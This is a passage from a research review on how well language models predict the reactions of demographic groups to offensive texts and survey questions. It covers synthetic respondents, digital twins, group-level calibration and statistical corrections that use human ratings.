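The demographic effects remained when Alipour and colleagues added the other factors. The odds that a model's label matched an annotator's were about 11% lower for Black annotators than for White ones. If a model matched 60% of White annotators' labels, it would match about 57% of Black annotators'. When they compared the models' labels with each group's average ratings, only this gap had the same direction in all five datasets. In POPQUORN, the gap between men and women changed direction depending on the sample.

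### Why profiles seem to help groups more than individuals

Wang and colleagues think that the mixed record of demographic prompting comes partly from testing it on individuals. Their argument uses the earlier formula, in which a rating is the sum of a baseline, a group deviation and a residual. Take n annotators of one text. Let ȳ be their average rating, p̄ the average of their baselines and group deviations, and m̄ the model's average prediction for them. The average rating is p̄ plus the average residual, so the model's error is:

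m̄ − ȳ = (m̄ − p̄) − average residual

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term. If the residuals are independent of one another and of the predictions, the cross term averages zero, and the average residual has a variance of σ² ÷ n, where σ² is the variance of a single residual. The expected squared error is therefore:

E[(m̄ − ȳ)²] = E[(m̄ − p̄)²] + σ² ÷ n

As in the earlier example with 24 people, a better model can reduce only the first term, while averaging shrinks the second.

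The table shows their results, averaged over three datasets. Nine models answered from a prompt alone, and four had further training on the task. In the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to reason about how the annotator's group might read the text. The rank correlation measures how well the predictions order texts from least to most offensive.

| Level and measure | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning about the group |
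|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, balanced accuracy (prompted) | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Individuals, balanced accuracy (trained) | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Groups, squared error (prompted) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Groups, squared error (trained) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Groups, rank correlation (prompted) | 0.269 | 0.295 | 0.301 |
| All annotators, squared error (prompted) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
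| All annotators, squared error (trained) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| All annotators, rank correlation (prompted) | 0.434 | 0.526 | 0.543 |

The derivation explains why a gain is easier to detect in averages, but not why the gain grows. Two models tested on the same ratings have the same noise term, which cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. Yet in the prompted models, the profile reduced the squared error by 0.033 for groups and by 0.059 for all annotators together. Knowledge of group differences can't explain the larger gain, because group deviations average to zero across the whole pool.

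A likelier reason is that profiles stop the model from giving everyone the same answer. The models answered yes or no for each annotator. Without profiles, the prompt is identical for everyone who rated a text, so nearly all the answers should be the same, and the share of yes answers will be close to 0 or 1. Suppose 30% of annotators object and the model answers no for every annotator. Its squared error is 0.09. If varied profiles turn a fifth of those answers into yes, the share becomes 0.20 and the error falls to 0.01. The error would fall by the same amount even if the profiles changed the wrong people's answers.

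Wang and colleagues also asked each model to estimate what share of a broad population would object to each text, and profiles improved these estimates too. Without profiles, the models predicted for 37% of the texts that fewer than 10% of people would object. With profiles, they predicted this for 27% of the texts, and it was actually true of 17%. Wang and colleagues conclude that mentioning a particular kind of reader makes a model less likely to assume that everyone agrees. This effect is useful, but it improves the baseline and doesn't require the model to know anything about the group.

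In a more direct test of their knowledge of the groups, the models stated whether an annotator's group would find a text more offensive than most people would, less offensive, or about the same. When the prompt gave a profile without asking for reasoning about it, the models nearly always answered "about the same". When it also asked for reasoning, their answers tracked which groups are stricter overall. They were much worse at identifying texts on which a group departs from its usual tendency, choosing the right direction less than 4 percentage points more often than chance.

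These answers did not clearly improve the models' final verdicts. In one experiment on POPQUORN, Wang and colleagues replaced the stated direction with one taken from a random text. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the reasoning step, this improved the F1 score for individual verdicts from 0.458 to 0.500 but slightly worsened the squared error for groups, from 0.180 to 0.188.

### A good score from the baseline alone

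These results suggest that a model can predict group means well without distinguishing between groups. In the example above, the most informative trait moves a typical group 11 points from the baseline, so a model that predicted the baseline perfectly and ignored the group would have an average squared error of 0.013. Without profiles, the prompted models' estimates of the baseline had a squared error of 0.065, although some of that is sampling error in the human ratings. Improving the baseline estimate can therefore remove far more error than learning every group difference.

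This matters for Amin and colleagues' claim that models estimate group reactions better than people do, because they based it on errors for one group at a time. A model with a good baseline could keep those errors low. They recognised the problem and designed a second test, called differential perspective-taking. For each comment, they subtracted the estimate for one gender from the estimate for another, and did the same with the real percentages. They then correlated the estimated and real differences across comments. A model that gives both genders the same estimate always predicts a difference of zero, so a good baseline does not help it on this test.

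Models and people were about equally good at estimating how women's and men's reactions differ. When people estimated the reactions of their own gender, their estimates had a correlation of 0.27 with the real differences. When they estimated the other gender's, the correlation was 0.35. The best model, GPT-5.1 with a medium amount of reasoning, reached 0.34. None of the differences between people and models were statistically significant. Even the highest correlation is low, since 0.35 means the estimates account for only about 12% of the variation in the real differences.

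People were better than the models at estimating differences between men and non-binary people. Their estimates for their own gender had a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting, 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning and 0.05 for the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.1 matched people only at its low and medium reasoning settings. Amin and colleagues attribute the gap to non-binary people's views seldom appearing in training text.

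Each comment has only about 15 non-binary ratings, so the real differences in this test are uncertain. That uncertainty lowers the correlations for both people and models, so both may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. It does not obviously favour either.

Neither people nor models could predict how women's reactions differ from non-binary people's. Amin and colleagues found that these two groups mostly agreed, so there was little difference to predict. The smallest models, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, could not predict the differences between any pair of groups.

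The first position therefore needs qualifying, because low error for a group shows that a model estimates people's general reactions well and captures at most a little of how that group differs. That may be enough for an advertiser who wants to know whether women will dislike a slogan. A developer who wants to know which replies will bother one group more than another needs evidence from a test of how well the model predicts differences between groups.

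### Does reasoning help?

Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning matters most for using demographic information well. Amin and colleagues, who tested something different, found that explicit reasoning can make estimates much worse, because models start judging the text themselves instead of predicting a group's reaction.

| | Wang and colleagues | Amin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
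| Prediction | Yes or no for one annotator, averaged afterwards | Percentage of a group that would object |
| Description of the reader | Several traits, such as country, age and gender | Gender only |
| Reasoning | One to three sentences under each of several fixed headings | The model's built-in reasoning mode, with no set format |
| Comparison | With and without the heading about the reader's group | Reasoning mode on and off |
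| Main evidence | Error for groups and for all annotators, and predicted direction of group differences | Error and average bias for non-binary people |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, even the versions without a profile included reasoning about the text, the norms it might break and how a broad audience would split. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of one extra heading, not of reasoning in general. They also switched off the built-in reasoning mode in every model but one. The heading on how a broad audience would split may prevent the drift that Amin and colleagues describe, because it keeps the reasoning focused on other people's reactions.

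Wang and colleagues also tried reasoning without fixed headings, and those results look more like Amin and colleagues' results. Without a profile in the prompt, free-form reasoning raised the squared error for groups from 0.265 to 0.312 in GPT-4o mini and from 0.189 to 0.232 in Claude Haiku 4.5. With a profile, it barely changed GPT-4o mini's error (0.211 without reasoning and 0.209 with it).

It is unclear whether the fixed headings help. GPT-4o mini's squared error for groups was 0.211 when it was given a profile and asked to answer at once, compared with 0.257 with the full set of headings. Haiku's error was also lower when it answered at once, at 0.175 compared with 0.198. But Haiku seldom called anything offensive when it answered at once. That keeps squared error low when most annotators don't object, but it misses many of the texts that do offend people. Its F1 score for individual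 verdicts was 0.242, compared with 0.398 with the headings.

More reasoning does not reliably help. Ni and colleagues tested models trained to find a single correct answer, and making them reason for longer did not significantly improve their predictions on divisive texts. In Amin and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1's correlation for differences between women and men fell from 0.34 at the medium reasoning setting to 0.20 at the highest.

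To settle the conflict, researchers would need to test every type of reasoning on the same models, texts and groups. Each model would answer in four ways: without reasoning first, after reasoning under fixed headings that include one about the group, after reasoning under the same headings minus that one, and in its built-in reasoning mode. It would do this both when predicting the percentage of a group that objects and when predicting individual verdicts. With about 170 raters per group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of 5 points on a text that 30% of people object to. Researchers would also need to score errors in the baseline separately from errors in group differences.

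As in the test of stereotyping proposed earlier, some prompts should contain a random profile. If the heading about the group improves predictions of group differences with real profiles but not with random ones, the model is using knowledge about the group. If real and random profiles reduce the overall error equally, the benefit comes from the cue that people disagree. If built-in reasoning worsens predictions of both percentages and individual verdicts while fixed headings improve both, the format of the reasoning explains the conflict between the two teams' results. If built-in reasoning worsens only the predictions of percentages, the conflict comes from what the two teams asked the models to predict.

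## What opinion surveys show about simulating groups

Researchers need well over a hundred raters per group to measure how two groups' reactions to a single text differ, and few collections of offence ratings come close to that number. Opinion surveys often reach it, because pollsters ask the same questions of thousands of people chosen to represent a country. Since 2023, political scientists have used the answers to test whether language models can stand in for groups of voters. They call a model a synthetic respondent when it answers a survey as a person with a given profile.

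Opinion surveys can measure a group's views much more precisely than offence datasets like DICES-350. If 30% of Black adults would give a certain answer, a survey with 600 Black respondents will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, while a group the size of those in DICES-350 will be off by nearly 10. Survey researchers can thus check whether a model correctly predicts how a group differs on a single question, whereas offence researchers have to average over hundreds of texts.

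The results may not carry over to offence, because a survey answer is a view on an issue, while offence is a reaction to particular words. A person can support stricter immigration laws and still be offended by a crude joke about immigrants. Two comments that make the same argument can also get very different reactions if one contains a slur.

Survey answers are also easier for a model to predict than offence ratings, for two reasons. Its training text probably includes news reports of how men and women, or Democrats and Republicans, answered similar questions, whereas nobody publishes the share of women who object to a given Reddit comment. Survey profiles also usually include the respondent's party, which predicts political opinions far better than age or gender does, while POPQUORN's profiles have no such trait. Failure on surveys is therefore stronger evidence that a model will predict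 offence badly than success would be that it will predict offence well.

### The first synthetic samples

This line of research took off in 2023, when Argyle, Busby and colleagues published *Out of One, Many*. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and gave GPT-3 a first-person description of each one's race, gender, age, party, ideology and a few other traits. The model then predicted how that person had voted. Sleegers reports in *AI-generated survey data* that predicted and reported votes had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 over three presidential elections, and notes that the method is meant for totals, not for individuals.

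That figure is a tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each vote reflects a continuous leaning toward one candidate or the other. If the vote were evenly split, it would mean that the prediction matched the reported vote for about 86% to 89% of people. But the profile included the person's party, and because the great majority of American partisans vote for their party's candidate, a rule that used only the party would probably have done about as well.

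The same year, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues examined which Americans a model resembles. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their measure, opinion alignment, is the similarity score introduced earlier for offensiveness ratings, averaged over all the questions.

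A model can get a high alignment score by guessing evenly. If a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options and the model gives each option 25%, the running totals differ by 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15. These differences add up to an earth mover's distance of 0.5 out of a possible 3, so the alignment is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83.

Santurkar and colleagues found that the models' opinions were about as far from the American public's as Democrats' and Republicans' are from each other on climate change. Without a profile of a group to imitate, base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models tuned on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. One tuned model gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. Adding a profile brought the models somewhat closer to most groups, but they still matched some groups better than others.

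In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of real respondents from the 2016 and 2020 election studies and asked how warmly each person would feel toward various political and social groups. The average answers were close to the human ones, but individual answers varied too little from one synthetic respondent to the next. The answers also shifted when the researchers reworded the prompt or repeated it a few months later.

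Bisbee and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how these feelings vary with people's traits. In 48% of cases, the estimate from synthetic answers differed significantly from the human one. Nearly a third of those estimates, or about 15% of all the relationships tested, had the opposite sign. Checking only the averages would not have revealed these errors. A wrong sign is the worst kind of error for someone comparing audiences, who might conclude that older readers mind a slogan more than younger ones when they mind it less.

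### Pew's test of digital twins

On September 30, 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a test of whether AI-generated answers can reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The researchers used digital twins, which are synthetic respondents built from detailed information about individual real people, and compared results across AI models. Digital twins should have an advantage over the short demographic profiles used in most offence research, because they give the model more information than race, age and gender.

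The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues also report that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal when real people were divided.

Pew is committed to interviewing people. Two days earlier, Deane (2026) had stated in *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work* that the center does not use AI to create or model public opinion. But Smith and colleagues published their prompts and the full list of variables in the profiles, so a company that sells synthetic surveys can rerun the test and dispute the results.

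Pew's result for Black adults strengthens a less certain finding from the offence data. In POPQUORN, models matched Black annotators' ratings poorly, perhaps partly because few Black annotators rated each text. National surveys typically include hundreds of Black respondents, so sampling noise is a much weaker explanation for Pew's result.

The larger errors for Republicans have at least two possible causes. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models lean liberal when they answer without a profile, and some of that leaning may remain when a model answers as a Republican. That would make Republican twins too moderate. Or the models may rely on a caricature of Republicans, which would make the twins too extreme. The second cause seems more likely to be the main one, since the twins generally exaggerated group differences. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) also found that models relied heavily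 on partisan stereotypes when they predicted survey answers. They found much less evidence that models used other traits accurately, and found that models did poorly on rarer groups.

### How a model can exaggerate some differences and erase others

Near-unanimous answers and exaggerated group differences could both result from a model giving each synthetic respondent the most likely answer for someone with that profile. If the profile names only the person's group, for example, this turns a small majority within the group into a unanimous one.

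| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, real people | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Question 1, most likely answers | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Question 2, real people | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Question 2, most likely answers | 100% | 100% | None |

The small gap on the first question becomes total because the groups are on opposite sides of 50%. The gap on the second question is twice as large, but it disappears because both groups are on the same side. More detailed profiles reduce this effect, because members of the same group then get different answers, but they don't remove it.

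In one extreme case, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic respondents how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market (*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*). Among the real people, 43% chose "somewhat important", 20% chose "extremely important", 23% gave a neutral answer, and the rest thought it unimportant. Every synthetic respondent chose "somewhat important", so the model matched the most common answer but showed no differences between groups.

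When a model is asked whether a group would find a text offensive, the most likely answer is usually "not offensive". A model that reports only that answer would therefore label a text harmless to two groups even if 10% of one and 30% of the other found it intolerable. Using the model's probabilities, or asking it for a percentage, avoids this problem, though the probabilities can still reflect stereotypes.

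Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found that models exaggerate the differences between groups on some topics and understate them on others. Ratto compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology and values. The groups were defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The models erased group differences in reported access to services, for example. They also rarely identified which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. A user therefore can't correct the predictions by shrinking every group difference by the same factor.

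Ratto also found that the models' answers for a group were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for that group. This is a demanding comparison, because the average comes from real people and the model has to estimate it. If 40% of all respondents and 45% of a group agree, the average misses the group by 5 points. A model that predicts 48% overall and 53% for the group gets the difference exactly right but misses the group by 8 points. Being less accurate than the average therefore does not prove that the model has no information about the group. The models' failure to identify which groups differ most is better evidence that they lack this information, because an error common to all groups could not cause it.

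Showing a text to a mixed sample of readers makes it possible to measure how offensive they find it on average. Ratto's results suggest that this average may be a better estimate for each group than a model's prediction from the group's name, unless the group differs greatly from the average.

### Verasight's tests

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with synthetic ones. It has tested them repeatedly since 2025, with increasingly elaborate methods. In the first test, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* compared 1,500 real respondents with 1,500 synthetic ones. The best model's figures for approval of Donald Trump and for voting intentions for Congress were off by about 4 percentage points on average, and the worst model's by 23. For the main demographic groups, the average error was about 8 points. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people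 unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reported that the error reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump, and that the synthetic respondents almost never answered "don't know".

More capable models did not help at first. The small GPT-4o mini did best of the five OpenAI models, and when Verasight added o3 and GPT-5, both did worse. In a second test, Morris, Leff and Enns (*The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*) let GPT-5 reason step by step and expanded each person's profile with their voting record and an answer about their attitudes. None of this reliably improved accuracy. The synthetic answers approximated real ones on the most common poll questions but failed on most new questions.

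Errors also grew when the questions moved away from politics. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, found an average error of 19.8 points on questions about brands and buying habits, and the synthetic respondents greatly overstated how much coffee people drink. Pollsters publish many figures on presidential approval but few on who drinks how much coffee. This suggests that models do best when their training data includes results from similar surveys. Reactions to a new slogan or comment are more like coffee drinking, with little published survey data for a model to learn from.

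For its fourth study, Verasight tried to build the best synthetic poll it could. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the poll's error was within about 2 points on Trump approval and voting intentions for Congress. Across all questions, the error was 6.6 points for the whole sample but 10.4 to 13.8 points within each party.

The overall figure can be so much more accurate than the group figures because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model's estimate is 12 points too high for Democrats and 12 points too low for Republicans, its total for the two parties is exactly right when they are the same size. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* also attributes the good totals in the first test to many group-level errors offsetting each other. An advertiser who checks a model only against a general audience could easily miss these errors.

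### An election the model could not have read about

In most of these tests, the model's training data may have included the survey results or reports of them. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem. Five weeks before the November elections, Morris, Leff and Enns predicted the results of 14 competitive Senate races. For each state, they drew 1,000 synthetic voters from a detailed breakdown of the population, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and recent party membership figures. GPT-6 Sol then estimated the probability that each synthetic voter would vote for each candidate.

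| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls were slightly more accurate than the synthetic voters. About two-thirds of their advantage in squared error comes from their smaller average lean, which is the error common to all the races. Removing that lean (by subtracting its square from the square of the typical error) leaves the error about particular states, which was about 6.0 points for the synthetic voters and 5.1 for the polls. With 14 races, that difference could easily be chance. The synthetic voters also relied on human data, since the researchers had weighted them to match a real election and real surveys.

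Morris and colleagues then tested how well the synthetic voters reproduced the differences between demographic groups in a large poll of real voters. The correlation was 0.79, so the model predicted fairly well which groups lean which way. But the differences it produced were too small, whereas Pew found them too large. Pew and Verasight used different questions, profiles and models, but part of the reason may be that Verasight kept the model's probabilities, which preserve uncertainty that a single answer leaves out. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

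A correlation of 0.79 is far higher than any in the offence data, where the best model in Amin and colleagues' test of differences between women and men reached 0.34. Differences in party loyalty are large, stable and thoroughly reported, while women and men usually differ only slightly over a comment, and nobody has written about the difference. This suggests that models can learn group differences when their training text describes them well, which it seldom does for reactions to a particular text.

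### Twins built from surveys and interviews

If demographic profiles contain too little information, adding more about each person might improve a model's predictions. Toubia and colleagues (2025) tested this in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a model that person's answers to a long survey, then compared the twin's behaviour with the person's. The average correlation was 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. They were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal information.

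The best-known favorable result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), for which Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave a model each transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a standard academic questionnaire, as that person. The model's answers matched the participants' own 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. With demographic profiles instead of interviews, it did 71% as well.

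These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a match rate and a correlation measure different things. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, a model that gives that answer for everyone will match 80% of them without capturing any differences between them. The 71% for demographic profiles suggests that part of the 85% reflects knowledge of common answers, so the 14 points that the interviews added are a better measure of what they contributed.

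Models usually predict some political and racial groups better than others. Park and colleagues found that giving models interviews instead of demographic profiles narrowed these gaps but did not close them. This supports the case for modelling individuals, since a model given a person's own words has less need to rely on assumptions about that person's group.

Few people who want to predict offence could interview each member of an audience for two hours. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) make this point about marketing in *Synthetic Personalities*, where firms instead have purchase records, loyalty-programme data and old surveys. Toubia and colleagues' results suggest that such general information helps little in predicting a new reaction. In the offence experiments, however, a few dozen of an annotator's own ratings improved predictions considerably. Past reactions to similar texts may be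 more informative than a long record of other information about a person.

### Which improvements reach the group level

Some favourable results concern only the general audience. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which synthetic consumers rated ideas for personal-care products. Their ratings, compared with 57 real surveys of 9,300 people, reached about 90% of the reliability of a human survey. This is good evidence that a model can rank ideas roughly correctly for a broad market, much as it can rank texts from least to most offensive, but it does not show that the model can predict which idea will appeal to women more than to men.

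Repeating a synthetic survey doesn't test its accuracy either. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran the same survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with real people and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples became very good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the real people's results, according to *Consistently Wrong* (2026) on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break.

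SimBench, a broader benchmark that includes the DICES conversations, scores a model by comparing its error with that of an even guess over all the options. An even guess scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 100, so the even guess that earned an opinion alignment of 0.83 on the four-option question above would score 0 here. The best model scored 41 when the benchmark appeared in 2025. On the same question, a model with that score would put about 12% of people on the wrong answer, compared with 20% for the even guess.

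Scores on the benchmark rose steadily with model size, so current models would probably do better. But as with offence, instruction tuning improved predictions where people mostly agree and worsened them where they are divided, and models had particular trouble when the prompt named a demographic group. Letting a model reason for longer did not help.

Training models on survey data has produced the clearest improvement in simulating groups. In 2025, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,362 survey questions and the distributions of answers from many demographic groups, about 70,000 distributions in all. This reduced the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46%, and the models also improved on surveys and groups that were not in the training data. Because the models were trained on whole distributions, they were not pushed toward a single most likely answer.

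Their measure combines the baseline with the group deviation, so some of the gain may come from better predictions for the public as a whole. Fine-tuning also isn't certain to work. In Verasight's second study, even models fine-tuned on real respondents' answers had trouble.

Nobody has yet assembled comparable data for offence. Even DICES-350 covers only 350 conversations, and it has so few raters per group that a model trained to reproduce its group differences would learn noise as well as real differences.

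## Whether predictions are calibrated for each group

A platform that puts a warning on every comment likely to offend more than 30% of a group needs accurate percentages as well as an accurate ranking of comments. Its predictions must be calibrated for that group, meaning that texts predicted to offend 30% of the group should offend about 30% of it on average. A model can be calibrated for the whole population without being calibrated for any group within it.

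Suppose a model predicts that 30% of readers will object to each of 200 comments. A majority group makes up 90% of readers, and on average 28% of its members object. A minority group makes up the other 10%, and on average 48% of its members object. The overall rate is 0.9 × 28% + 0.1 × 48% = 30%, so the model is calibrated for readers in general. But if the same prediction is applied to each group, it is 2 points too high for the majority and 18 points too low for the minority.

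A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires predictions to be calibrated within every listed group, even when groups overlap, as women and people over 60 do. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures a group's error by squaring the gap between predicted and observed rates at each predicted level, then averaging the squares, weighted by how often each level occurs. Every prediction in the example is 30%, so the error is 0.02² = 0.0004 for the majority and 0.18² = 0.0324 for the minority.

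Calibration alone doesn't make predictions useful. If half of the 200 comments offend 8% of the minority and the other half offend 88%, a model that predicts 48% for all of them is calibrated for that group but cannot distinguish the two halves. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, found this problem when they tested eight models on 14 rating tasks, including offensiveness and hate speech. Each model scored a text and estimated the probability that its score was close to the human one. GPT-5-mini ranked texts best, but its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 47 points on average. Standard corrections, fitted to 1,000 examples per dataset, often cut such gaps to about 3 points, largely by giving every prediction nearly the same confidence. The study did not compare groups of raters.

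### When there is no single correct label

The usual calibration measure compares a model's confidence with how often its answer matches the majority label, which is misleading when people disagree. If 30% of a group would object to each of 100 texts, a perfect model gives "not offensive" a probability of 70% for each one. The majority label is "not offensive" for all 100, so the model is always right but only 70% confident, and its measured calibration error is 30 points. The model could reduce this error to zero only by wrongly predicting that nobody would object.

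Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the usual measure of calibration error can mislead when people disagree. They used a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was logically related. An ideal classifier that predicted the exact share of votes for each answer had an error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model. Rescaling RoBERTa's confidence reduced its error to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with the vote shares for each text instead.

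Correcting a model's confidence to fit majority labels can make it less calibrated to how people actually vote. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, created artificial data in which voters split 70% to 30% on some items and the rest had one clear answer. Rescaling the model's confidence to fit the majority labels lowered its calibration error against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised its error against the actual votes from 6.3% to 9.6%. Fitting the correction to individual votes avoids this problem. In their tests on images and sentence pairs, using one randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as using the full distribution of votes. This is encouraging for offence research, where few texts have many ratings from any one group.

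### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

Occhipinti and colleagues found that base models averaged 0.919 on the spread index described earlier, while instruction-tuned models averaged 0.274. A group whose ratings split 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% over the five options would score about 0.91, and a group with 84% on one option and 16% on another would score about 0.27. A tuned model therefore tends to predict near-agreement within a group. This is overconfidence only if the real group is more divided, which the index does not measure. The base models' predictions could equally be too spread out.

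Tests on questions with correct answers show overconfidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and instruction tuning harms their calibration even when it improves their accuracy. One suggested cause is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. The same paper attributes part of the problem to the conversational format, because tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user provides it. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that tuned models were worse calibrated than base models whatever the chat template, so the format does not fully explain the problem.

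How much this matters for group predictions depends on what the model is asked. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 survey questions about economics. In one test, the models answered repeatedly as members of a group, and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, the models estimated what share of the group would choose each option. The table shows the average percentage of people each model placed on the wrong answer.

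| Model | Answering as members: base | Answering as members: tuned | Stating shares: base | Stating shares: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Guessing evenly across the options misplaced 27.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which only stated shares, misplaced 14.2%. When the tuned models answered as members of a group, they also roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

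This may partly explain why Amin and colleagues, who asked for percentages, got better results than researchers who had models play group members. Asking for a percentage does not fully solve the problem, because Amin and colleagues also found that instruction tuning increased Gemma's average bias. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured distance from human answers, not calibration, so their results do not show whether a stated 30% can be trusted.

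### Confidence intervals that miss the group

Researchers who use a model to estimate a group's average rating usually report a confidence interval. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Adding simulated answers narrows the interval but doesn't correct the model's errors. Suppose 30% of a group would object to a text, but 40% of the model's simulated members do. With 100 simulated answers, the interval extends about 10 points either side of the estimate and contains the true value slightly less than half the time. With 1,000 answers, it extends only 3 points and almost never contains the true value. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* therefore widens the interval to allow for the gap between simulated and real people.

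Mehrotra and colleagues measured coverage for offensiveness and politeness, using 1,000 POPQUORN ratings for each. GPT-5.2 rated the texts in three ways: from the text alone, with the rater's demographic profile, and with a few human-rated examples. The researchers compared the model's average rating for each age group with the human average, over 20 trials. The last two rows of the table combine the model's ratings with 200 human ratings. Errors are in percentage points.

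| Method (offensiveness) | Average coverage | Average error | Error, 18–34 | Error, 35–49 | Error, 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text alone | 11.7% | 20.1 | 14.1 | 18.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with profile | 13.3% | 19.7 | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with examples | 53.3% | 14.2 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 |
| Corrected, uniform sampling | 95.0% | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Corrected, targeted sampling | 95.0% | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

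With the profile, none of the intervals for people aged 35 to 49 contained the true average. For people aged 50 and over, the error exceeded 24 points with every version of the prompt. That is more than three-quarters of the overall base rate for offensiveness, which Mehrotra and colleagues give as 32%.

These errors show that GPT-5.2's predictions are not calibrated for the older group, because predictions that are right on average at every level must also have the right overall average. A correct overall average is a weaker requirement than calibration, because a model could still meet it while predicting too much offence at mild comments and too little at severe ones.

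Mehrotra and colleagues tested eight models with all three prompts across the available demographic groups, and none reached 95% coverage on either task. Median coverage for offensiveness was 9%. Adding examples to the prompt usually helped most. For Claude Haiku 4.5, examples cut the average error from 28.9 points to 5.3, while a profile raised it to 48.4. Politeness was easier to predict. In the age-group test, GPT-5.2's politeness intervals covered the true average 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the prompt.

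Coverage also depends on the width of the intervals, so it is a poor measure of accuracy by itself. GPT-5.2 with examples had an average error of about 14 points in both tests, but its intervals covered 53% of the true averages in the age-group test and only 9% in the broader test, most likely because they were narrower in the broader test.

### Correcting a model with human ratings

The correction builds on prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap model predictions with a small number of human labels. Mehrotra and colleagues adapted it to estimate a separate average for each group:

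1. The model rates every text.
2. Researchers collect 100 human ratings at random.
3. They train a simple predictor to estimate, from a person's demographic traits, how far the model's rating will be from that person's.
4. They collect another 100 ratings in three batches, sampling more heavily from people for whom they expect large errors. They retrain the predictor after each batch.
5. They use the human ratings to correct the model's average for each group, and calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the data.

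In the experiment the human ratings already existed, so collecting one meant revealing it. The fifth step uses this estimate for each group:

estimate = H + λ(M − m)

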